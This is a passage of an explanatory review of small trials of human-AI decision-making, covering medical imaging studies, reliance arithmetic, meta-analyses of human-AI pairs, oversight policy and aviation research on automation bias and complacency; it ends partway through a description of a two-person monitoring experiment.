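# Small trials of human and AI decision-making, and what automation research says about operators

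## What is tested when a person and an AI decide together?

A decision aid is a system that gives information or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Examples include cockpit warning systems, software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, and a chatbot that a doctor consults before making their own decision. Engineers can measure how often an aid is right without involving its users, but this doesn't show how good the final decisions will be, because a person may follow wrong advice or ignore correct advice. Trials of human and AI decision-making measure those final decisions. They grew out of human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, whose researchers were observing how pilots and plant operators used automation decades before physicians were given language models.

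In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 US physicians looked through 750 still images from fetal ultrasound examinations. When a physician opens an image, such as a view of the heart's four chambers, the software, Sonio Suspect, displays a verdict on each abnormality it can check in that view, usually "suspected" or "not suspected". The physician can zoom in and measure, and is free to disagree with the software. They then report any abnormality with a confidence score from one to ten. The average reading took 23 seconds.

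The same physicians read the same images without the software, in a session at least 28 days apart. They recognised 54.2% of the abnormal findings unaided and 88.5% with the software, which also led them to raise fewer false alarms. These gains come from a study whose authors include staff of the software's maker. The software disagreed with a panel of experts in 12% of cases. The physicians went along with it 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality and about three times in four when it raised a false alarm.

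### How much of the work the machine does

Software could do less than this for a physician, or much more. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. This framework is still in common use. Caring for a hospital patient with a worsening infection can involve all four stages.

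- Acquiring information: a bedside monitor tracks temperature and heart rate and draws the nurse's attention to the abnormal values.
- Analysing it: software combines those values with the laboratory results and reports that the patient probably has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.
- Selecting an action: the software recommends a particular antibiotic at a particular dose.
- Carrying it out: an automatic infusion pump delivers the drug.

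Sonio Suspect stops at analysis. It labels a finding and leaves it to the physician to order more tests or refer the patient.

A designer can automate any of these stages slightly or almost completely. At the stage of selecting an action, software might list several treatments, name one, or go ahead with its choice unless a clinician objects. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does overall, and it rises as the machine moves into later stages and as it does more within a stage. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose this degree deliberately, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A physician with an empty screen searches for abnormalities, but when the screen shows "suspected", the job becomes mostly checking, which is a different skill. The step from automating analysis to automating selection deserves particular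 care, since process-control experiments suggest that this is where people begin to cope badly when the machine fails.

### Three conditions

A full trial tests a person alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Comparing the joint result with the person's shows whether the AI improves the person's decisions, and comparing it with the AI's shows whether the person adds anything. A trial can find a benefit in one comparison and none in the other. The ultrasound physicians did far better with the software than without it. But if the software agreed with the experts in 88% of cases, a physician who simply copied it would have done about as well as the physicians did with its help, as far as the figures can be compared.

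Two other studies of image reading give results for all three conditions. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, five readers looked for strokes that are hard to see on a brain scan. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists examined children's abdominal X-rays for intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next.

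| Share recognised correctly | AI alone | Human alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a stroke | 94.1% | 74.6% | 90.6% |
| Scans without a stroke | 50.0% | 88.8% | 84.0% |
| X-rays with the bowel condition | 81.7% | 49.7% | 47.6% |
| X-rays without the bowel condition | 81.7% | 77.1% | 93.0% |

The stroke AI found nearly every stroke but raised a false alarm on half of the stroke-free scans. With its help, readers caught most of the strokes they had missed on their own and accepted few of its false alarms. Based on the combined counts, readers with the AI were right in 88% of readings, compared with 79% for readers alone and 80% for the AI alone.

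In the X-ray study, by contrast, the radiologists had an AI that caught 82% of the affected children, yet with its help they still caught fewer than half. So in at least a third of the readings of affected children, the AI flagged the condition and the radiologist dismissed the flag. False alarms fell sharply, mostly because of one radiologist who had raised a great many. The radiologists seem to have accepted the AI's negative results and discounted its positive ones.

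### Following and rejecting advice

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, uses the terms the same way. The X-ray radiologists who dismissed correct flags were underrelying, and the ultrasound physicians who went along when the AI missed an abnormality were overrelying.

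In that last case, the physicians missed nearly half of the abnormal findings when they worked without any software, so they would have missed some of the same findings with or without it. This makes it unclear whether the software misled them or merely failed to help. Some researchers build this distinction into their definition of overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a person first decides correctly without help, then sees wrong advice and switches to it. This definition is cleaner, but it requires the trial to collect an unaided decision first.

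Another complication is that both words depend on hindsight. Someone who is right 70% of the time is sensible to defer to an AI that is right 95% of the time, even on a day when the AI is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) therefore separates reliance graded by outcome from reliance graded by strategy, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. The plain definitions grade by outcome, so they don't show whether the person's choice was sensible.

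### A worked example

The arithmetic is simplest for a yes-or-no decision, because a person who rejects a wrong answer automatically lands on the right one. (With five possible diagnoses, a person can reject a wrong one and pick another wrong one.) The final decision can then come out right in two ways. Either the AI is right and the person accepts its advice, or the AI is wrong and the person rejects it. Writing P for probability:

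Joint accuracy = P(AI right) × P(person accepts right advice) + P(AI wrong) × P(person rejects wrong advice)

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person accepts 95% of its right advice. Over 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 900, and the person accepts its advice in 855 of those and rejects it in 45. If the person rejects 30% of the wrong advice in the other 100 cases, the pair gets 885 decisions right, fewer than the 900 the AI would get alone. If the person rejects 80% of the wrong advice, the pair gets 935 right. The break-even point is 45%, where the person corrects 45 of the AI's errors and introduces 45 of their own.

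The AI is the same in both versions, so no amount of testing it by itself would show which result to expect.

How many joint decisions are right depends on whether the person can tell right advice from wrong. Somebody who cannot will accept both equally often. If 900 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations are right, accepting 95% of both kinds gives 855 + 5 = 860 right decisions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove that with any AI better than a coin toss, such a person can at best expect to match its accuracy, and only by accepting every recommendation. They also show that the rate of agreement alone is a poor measure of decision quality. With an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten, a person who follows seven of its ten recommendations can be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which seven they follow.

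A better AI also leaves the person less room to help. If the AI is right 99% of the time, it makes only ten errors in 1,000 cases, and a person who rejects 5% of its right advice loses about 50 correct answers. To do better than the AI alone, that person would have to accept roughly 99% of the right advice and notice nearly all the errors.

Real participants can be much less accurate than the AI. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, had already given a verdict on each car, and the experimenters picked the cars so that it was right about exactly 75% of them. Participants who saw only its overall verdict accepted 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. By the formula, their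 accuracy was 0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438, or about 61.8%. Most of their errors came from underreliance, meaning they rejected advice that was right. Even if they had caught all the AI's errors, they would have reached only about 76%, hardly better than the 75% they would have reached by copying it.

Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with a written explanation for each. They accepted 77.4% of the right advice and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice, so they responded correctly to 66.9% of the advice overall. They did better by agreeing with the AI more often. If anything, they caught fewer of its errors, although that drop is small enough to be due to chance. The experiment had no human-alone condition, so it can't show whether the participants would have done better or worse without the AI.

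### How wrong advice gets through

The formula counts the wrong advice that people accept but doesn't show how they came to accept it. Human-factors researchers have separate terms for two such errors, which Skitka distinguishes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not point it out, and a commission error when they act on wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. In the ultrasound trial, a physician who passes over a misplaced blood vessel because the screen reads "not suspected" makes an omission error. A physician who reports a defect because the screen reads "suspected", although a normal heart is in plain view, makes a commission error.

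People miss problems even without an aid, so to find out how many omissions the aid causes, experimenters have to count how often people in the human-alone condition miss the same problems. A commission error in this sense cannot occur without an aid, because there is no advice to follow, so the human-alone condition provides no baseline for it.

Automation bias is the habit of using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself, and it produces both errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how the idea came into medicine from aviation research. The review defines automation bias as accepting a recommendation while disregarding contrary information, which is closer to the commission error alone. The broader definition is more useful for trials because it also covers a physician who never looked for contrary information.

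Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failures require. For example, an ultrasound reader who has seen two hundred correct outputs in a row might stop zooming in on images marked "not suspected". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that time, links complacency to situations where several tasks compete for a person's attention, and treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where attention goes. When the software is right, a reader who has stopped checking is as accurate as one who still checks, and faster, so complacency can lower accuracy only in cases where the software is wrong.

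### What makes a trial small and controlled

These trials are small in that they have tens to hundreds of participants. Each participant makes many decisions, so the decision counts are much larger. The 13 ultrasound physicians produced 19,500 readings in total, and the 240 car judges gave 3,840 verdicts.

A trial first has to control who gets the aid. If people could choose, enthusiasts would take it and sceptics would not, so any difference in results might come from the people rather than the aid. Mishra and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 60 participants to each of four versions of the display, so the groups differed in skill and trust in computers only by chance. Morisset and colleagues had only 13 physicians, and random assignment could easily have produced lopsided groups. They instead had every physician read every image under both conditions, and relied on the four-week gap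 to dull the memory of the first reading.

Scoring a decision requires a right answer, and some decisions, such as which of two good applicants to hire, may never have one. Three automotive experts supplied the answers for the cars. For the ultrasound images, three experts judged whether each abnormality was present, and the majority view counted as right. These experts did not know the eventual diagnosis, so a "right" answer in that trial is one that matches the panel's reading of the image, which is close to the truth about the fetus but not identical to it.

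Finally, a mistake in the trial must harm nobody. The ultrasound images came from examinations done between 2016 and 2024, so a physician who overlooked a heart defect in one of them changed no one's care. Experimenters can therefore include as many AI errors as they need and not intervene when people follow them. But this also removes consequences that might make people careful. For example, the participants who judged the car received £2.50 whatever they answered and did not have to buy it.

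## Why test on a small scale before wide use?

An organisation that buys a decision aid usually knows how the aid scored on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers, but not how well its own staff will decide with it. The benchmark score may not predict this, and a small trial lets the organisation find out before everyone depends on the aid. Without a trial, a flaw in the aid can reach every user at once, rare failures can stay hidden, and staff may have reorganised their work around the aid by the time anyone notices a problem.

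### The benchmark figure and the pair

Experiments confirm what the worked example in the previous section showed, that the AI's accuracy alone does not determine how accurate a person working with it will be. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two unrelated tasks, with the same interface and pool of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the pair did worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the pair did better than either alone.

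That experiment is one of 106 that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled statistically in a meta-analysis. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 effects, each a comparison of human alone, AI alone and human with AI. To put different tasks on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference in average performance by the spread of individual scores, a measure called Hedges' g. Human-AI pairs did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

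When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This fits the bird and hotel-review examples but remains a hypothesis. The type of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when they chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to do better when they produced open-ended content such as text or images (g = 0.19), although the second figure is based on only 34 effects and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no detectable difference on average.

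Nearly all the variation among the results reflected real differences between experiments, so a hospital or a bank cannot use these averages to predict its own result with a particular aid.

### Do newer systems and better trials change the picture?

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older classifiers and prediction models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The second estimate shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. It also rests on far less evidence than the first, because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The human checks on the agents' work were small.

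Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 result is too pessimistic because of how researchers designed the experiments. They reviewed all 74 papers behind it. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and without learning which answers had been right. Only ten papers included outcome feedback. Among experiments that gave people explanations of the AI's advice, those with feedback tended towards a gain over the better partner alone (g = 0.30, with an interval that includes zero), while those without it showed a clear loss (g = −0.31).

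This criticism is reasonable, though none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible. Whether a trial should include feedback also depends on whether the job provides it. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the forecast was right, but a doctor reading scans may not find out for months, if ever, so a trial without feedback may be more realistic for the doctor.

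In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) use mathematics to help explain why a strong AI can make a gain harder to achieve. They consider whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are right in each case. Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final answer is the one they share. As in the worked example, the pair then beats the AI only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. The pair beats the person only if the AI's advice corrects more of the person's answers than it spoils. A gain over both requires both conditions, and partners who make the same mistakes cannot correct each other's. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which people may stop correcting an AI that is much the stronger partner, even where their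 corrections would have helped.

### Flaws that spread, failures that hide

A thousand clinicians working unaided make many different mistakes, and a colleague's second opinion catches some of them. If all thousand use software that misses the same unusual form of a disease, the second reader sees the same wrong result on screen as the first.

The flaw in a system can lie in its screen rather than its model. The prison service in Catalonia uses a system called RisCanvi to predict whether an inmate will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes this kind of process, in which the official sees the assessment first and then presses one button to validate it or another to modify it. Officials agree with the algorithm 96.8% of the time, although only about 18% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. Much of that agreement may be justified, since an algorithm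 can be right about most of the people it does not flag. But officials never record their own judgement before seeing the algorithm's assessment, so the service cannot tell from its records how often they would have decided differently. A designer could have measured that by trying two versions of the screen on a few dozen officials before every prison used the same one.

Rare failures are hard to study in everyday use for a different reason. Suppose an aid wrongly gives the all-clear once in 1,000 cases and a reader handles 20 cases a day. The reader will meet such a case about once in 50 working days. If the reader accepts the all-clear, the record shows an aid and a reader in agreement, exactly as it does when both are right. In a trial, experimenters can use planted errors, wrong recommendations that they put in on purpose. If 20 readers each judge 100 cases with ten planted errors among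 them, the experimenters observe 200 encounters with a wrong all-clear, and at a minute a case each reader needs less than two hours. (Errors this frequent may also put readers on their guard, so the mix needs care.)

The claim about staffing and skills has the least evidence. It is plausible that a department with a good aid will hire fewer second readers and train its juniors with the aid switched on, and that it could not quickly reverse either choice if the aid worked poorly. But few trials run long enough to check. Vaccaro and colleagues say their pooled results do not establish effects on learning or skill retention. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies up to October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than outcomes for patients or the health system.

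Research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives one indirect reason to take the worry seriously. People did better when they were free to consider other information and override a system's wrong recommendations, which was more feasible where they had experience of making the decisions without the system. An organisation has such people when it introduces an aid, but may have fewer of them ten years later.

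### A person who can correct the machine

A common response to these risks is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who can change or reject the machine's output before it takes effect. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested how this affects people's willingness to use an algorithm and the accuracy of the result.

Experimenters asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them university students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. Each student's profile listed nine facts, such as favourite subject and family economic status. Participants chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or another person. The experimenters had selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentile points, and they told participants that both were equally accurate on average. The chosen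 estimate became the answer for 108 participants, while the other 184 could adjust it.

People who had to accept the estimate as it stood chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points but made the answers slightly worse. The average error in predicted rank was 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 when no one could change the estimate. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't simply rubber-stamping them. But they adjusted estimates with large errors slightly less often than the others (60% versus 64%), and by smaller amounts.

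The loss of accuracy is small, and the task gave participants little chance to do better. They saw the same nine facts as the model, so a student profile that misled the model would probably mislead them too. But a doctor who can examine the patient has information that the software lacks. The experiment does show that allowing people to intervene doesn't enable them to tell when they should, even though the participants overwhelmingly wanted a human to monitor important automated decisions.

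Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they can't. In his view the policies can do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the human who is supposed to catch its errors. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the system. In an earlier paper, *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen ran two experiments on people who decide with an algorithm's help and also found significant limits to such arrangements.

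The readers of stroke scans in the previous section rejected most of their AI's false alarms, so it would be wrong to conclude that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. But that finding comes from five readers and one AI, so Green's demand for evidence in each case still applies.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the most prominent of these rules, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the article names), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These are conditions for good oversight, but the article does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A provider could therefore supply the override button, the manual and a warning about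 automation bias without knowing whether anyone overrides the right recommendations.

The article does not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). Providers therefore have at least a year to find out whether their overseers can do what the law will require of them.

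### Using a trial to divide the work

A trial can also show which cases people should decide. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) worked this out for fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could look things up, and they earned more for accurate answers. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

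In the first stage, 1,501 Americans judged 30 statements each with the AI's probability on screen. From their answers, Agarwal and colleagues estimated a single curve, V(x), the chance that a person judges correctly after seeing the probability x. They compared it with the accuracy of simply following the AI, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. At x = 0.5, the AI is no better than a coin toss, while people were right 62% of the time. At x = 0.9, following the AI is right 90% of the time, and people did worse because they sometimes overruled it. The curves cross at about x = 0.33 and x = 0.69, so the most answers are right when the AI decides the cases outside that range and people decide those inside it.

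The same curve predicts how other arrangements would perform, including untried ones. In the second stage, the researchers tested five arrangements on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements in total.

| Arrangement | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy measured in the second |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
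| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case and see its probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three rough levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the observed result. Following the AI on every statement would have given 73.3% accuracy. People improved on that, and the improvement came from the uncertain cases. Seeing the AI's probability made almost no difference on those cases. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, rather than from any exchange between them.

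Agarwal and colleagues also examined why people overruled a confident AI. The participants gave about the right weight to the AI but too much to their own opinions. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. In an earlier study that Agarwal and Moehring also worked on, professional radiologists gave too little weight to the AI and were not overconfident. Training that suited the fact-checkers would have missed the radiologists' problem, which is a good reason to run a trial with the people who will use the aid.

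### Three objections

A small trial can compare people who use an aid with people who decide alone. Many organisations would rather release the aid and monitor the results, but once everyone has it, there is no human-alone condition left to compare with. The right answers may also arrive late or never. Sele and Chugunova gave their participants no feedback because, in many real uses of algorithms, nobody can tell straight away whether a prediction was correct. A bank that rejects a loan applicant on an aid's advice never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. Where monitoring does reveal a problem, people have already been harmed. Organisations still need to monitor after a trial, because a few hundred cases will not contain the failures that nobody thought to include.

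The fieldwork for a trial can be quick, although some people complain that trials are too slow for models that change every few months. Agarwal and colleagues collected their data in July and September 2024, and the median participant in the first stage needed 44 minutes. They were still revising the paper two years later, but a company testing its own product does not have to wait for a journal.

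Some trial results, such as measurements of how people respond to advice, can also remain useful to a developer after the model is replaced. In the 2026 revision, the researchers kept their curve for human behaviour and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. Without recruiting more participants, they estimated that the best arrangement would now leave 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5%. This assumes that people respond to a stated 80% in the same way whichever model it comes from, which they might not do once a model has a reputation.

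The same estimates support the argument that a strong AI should decide alone. GPT-5.6 Sol would get 86.4% of the statements right by itself, almost as many as the 86.7% in the best arrangement with people. (The true figures are probably higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent model errors that the researchers checked involved wrong or ambiguous reference answers.) If people made every decision with the model's probability in front of them, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses wherever the AI was the stronger partner, which suggests that this pattern is not limited to fact-checking.

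For some tasks, a good trial may well lead to a recommendation to remove the person. But someone first has to show that the AI does better than people on the cases in question, and a benchmark score can't show this without a measurement of how well the people do. An AI with 73% accuracy was much better than the participants at spotting fake reviews but worse than they were at identifying birds. Overall accuracy also counts every error equally, although a missed heart defect and an unnecessary second scan are very different mistakes. Where the law or the public insists that a person make the final decision, the organisation can't fully automate it and still has to find out how well that person decides with the AI's advice.

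## What did aviation experiments show about people who monitor automation?

In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning software that would warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft might collide. The planners knew the software would miss some conflicts and expected controllers to catch them. Nobody knew whether a controller who had come to rely on the warnings would still look for the conflicts it missed. Psychologists first studied the question with students at simulated radar screens and cockpit displays, and later with airline pilots.

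### A first experiment finds no complacency

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and each aircraft had a label giving its altitude and speed. The hard part was noticing when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which required constantly comparing labels. Half the students had an aid that announced such pairs. It caught 22 of the 24 in the session. The students knew that it would miss a few and that catching those was an important part of their task.

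The aid missed two conflicts for each student who used it, 40 in all, and those students noticed 35 of them. The students without the aid noticed 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the aided group would do worse, and that its disadvantage would grow during the session. Aided students did take longer to notice the first missed conflict, averaging 28 seconds compared with 14 for the unaided students. The difference in time had nearly disappeared by the second missed conflict, mostly because the unaided students had slowed down.

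This result is weaker evidence against complacency than it looks. Every student caught the first conflict that the aid missed, so the comparison of detection rates depends on the second, which 15 of 20 aided students and 16 of 20 unaided students noticed. With groups that small, the aid's true effect on detection of the second conflict could be anything from an increase of 20 percentage points to a decrease of 30. The students also had to watch for a fault that the aid never announced, in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, so even someone who trusted the aid completely had a reason to keep looking at every label.

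Thackray and Touchstone thought motivation might explain the result, since the students took their role as backup seriously. They warned against assuming that controllers would stay as alert over longer periods with software that rarely failed. The students also had only one screen to watch, which turned out to be very important.

### Several tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people three tasks at the same time in a simple flight simulation. Participants tracked a moving target by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel, while automation did the third task, watching for system malfunctions. The automation missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. Over four half-hour sessions, the automation's reliability stayed either low or high for some participants and switched between the two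 every ten minutes for others.

People noticed 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught nearly every failure whether or not reliability was constant, so the failures were easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other tasks.

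The usual explanation is that people learn to give their attention to the task that needs their hands. A target that drifts off centre needs immediate correction, and a person who neglects it sees the consequence at once. Gauges that a computer is already watching usually need nothing, so people doing both tasks look at the gauges less and less. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention while the automation works. Divided attention also explains why complacency disappears when the gauges are the only task. Variable reliability may protect against complacency because people regularly go through ten-minute periods in which the automation misses a lot and checking is useful.

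The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

One objection is that automation in these experiments failed far more often than any airline would tolerate. Frequent failures could make people more careful than they would be in a real cockpit, because they expect trouble, or more resigned. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested automation that failed only once. About half the participants noticed the failure when they had several tasks to perform. That figure is rough, because each person gives only one yes-or-no result and a precise estimate would need many people, but it gives no sign that people become vigilant when failures are rare.

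### Eighty students with an imperfect aid

Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant with variable automation. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. In their experiment, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. The students used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. If a student didn't react within ten seconds, the gauge returned to normal.

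Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly. It gave no prompt for six, and for another six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid therefore caused nearly all of the aided students' omission errors. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and almost a quarter followed all six.

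Too much faith in the aid can't fully explain the errors. The aid detected 94% of events and its directives were right 94% of the time. The students underestimated these rates, at about 81% and 82%, but still didn't check the aid. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (0.66). But they reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

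Skitka's results also raise a problem for the attention account. If the aid freed people to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it didn't measurably improve, and they found the session no easier than the unaided students did. They may not have used some of the freed attention. Skitka's explanation, in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), is that "people like to take short cuts". The article also compares the aid to a teammate. People tend to put in less effort when someone else shares the job, and they may do the same when a computer shares it.

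### When does such an aid do more harm than good?

Despite these errors, the students with the aid got more events right overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68. That total combines a large gain on some events with a large loss on others.

| Events | Right with the aid | Right without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 with no prompt from the aid | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
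| 6 with a wrong directive from the aid | 2.08 | about 6 | −3.92 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid gained each student about 11.2 correct responses where it worked and lost them about 6.2 where it failed. If every error is equally serious, the aid is worth having. Now suppose that an error on an ordinary event costs 1 unit and an error on an event where the aid fails costs k units. The aid does net harm when

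6.2 × k > 11.2, which means k > 1.8.

If errors on the failure events are about twice as serious as errors on the other events, the students would have been better off without the aid. We can't determine this ratio, k, from the experiment, because every event called for the same sort of button press. In a cockpit, though, an aid might mostly save pilots from slow routine responses but occasionally lead them to shut down a healthy engine.

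The figure of 1.8 is only an illustration, partly because of how Skitka's team scored the events. On the six unprompted events, any response counted as correct, even the wrong button, because it showed that the student had noticed something. On ordinary events, only the right response counted. This probably explains why unaided students scored 97% on the unprompted events but 82% on the ordinary ones. They also got full marks on the six events with wrong directives, because they had no directive to follow. Both rules favor the unaided group. If unaided students had also scored 82% on the unprompted events, with aided scores unchanged, the loss would fall to about 5.3 and the break-even would rise to 2.1.

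The frequency of failures matters much more than the scoring. The aid in this experiment failed on 12 events in 100. If it had failed on only one, and students had responded to each type of event as they did before, the gain would have been about 12.6 correct responses and the loss about 0.5. An error on the failure event would then have to be about 24 times as serious as an ordinary error before the aid did net harm. People might check a more reliable aid less, but even if they got every failure wrong with the aid and every one right without it, an error on a failure would still have to be more than 12 times as serious. A very reliable aid can therefore do net harm only where its rare failures lead to disproportionately serious errors, as they do in aviation.

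### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

Students with ten minutes' practice may be easier to mislead than professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested airline pilots who were used to cockpits with computer displays. During simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco, the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. None of the other indications of a fire was present, and the researchers had reminded the pilots during flight preparation that there were five such indications.

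According to Aviation Today, virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that a warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. By their own standard, shutting it down was a commission error, though a pilot could defend it as caution because ignoring a real fire is far worse than flying on without one engine.

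Looking back on these studies in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) reports that several of the pilots justified the shutdown by recalling other indications of fire that had never existed. Mosier calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots know what a fire should look like and see what they expect. This is a good reason for anyone running a trial to record what people look at and do, since their later explanations may be sincere but wrong.

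Aviation Today also describes another team's comparison, which suggests that equipment changes what crews do. When pilots had to decide whether to shut down an engine, 75% of the crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut it down, compared with 25% of the pilots who used paper checklists.

Mosier and colleagues tried to make some of the pilots more careful by making them accountable for how they flew, but this had no significant effect. However, they found that pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Because this feeling wasn't randomly assigned, it may not have caused the difference. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more often.

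In a later study that Mosier summarises, pilots looked at more information and took longer to reach a diagnosis when their instruments disagreed. But when they had to decide quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and reached less accurate diagnoses.

### A second person, a reminder and training

Airliners have two pilots, so Skitka's team tested whether a second person catches some of what the first misses. They used a shorter version of the same simulation with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew. The other was also responsible for monitoring the instruments, and had a sheet of two-digit multiplications to stand in for a co-pilot's other work.

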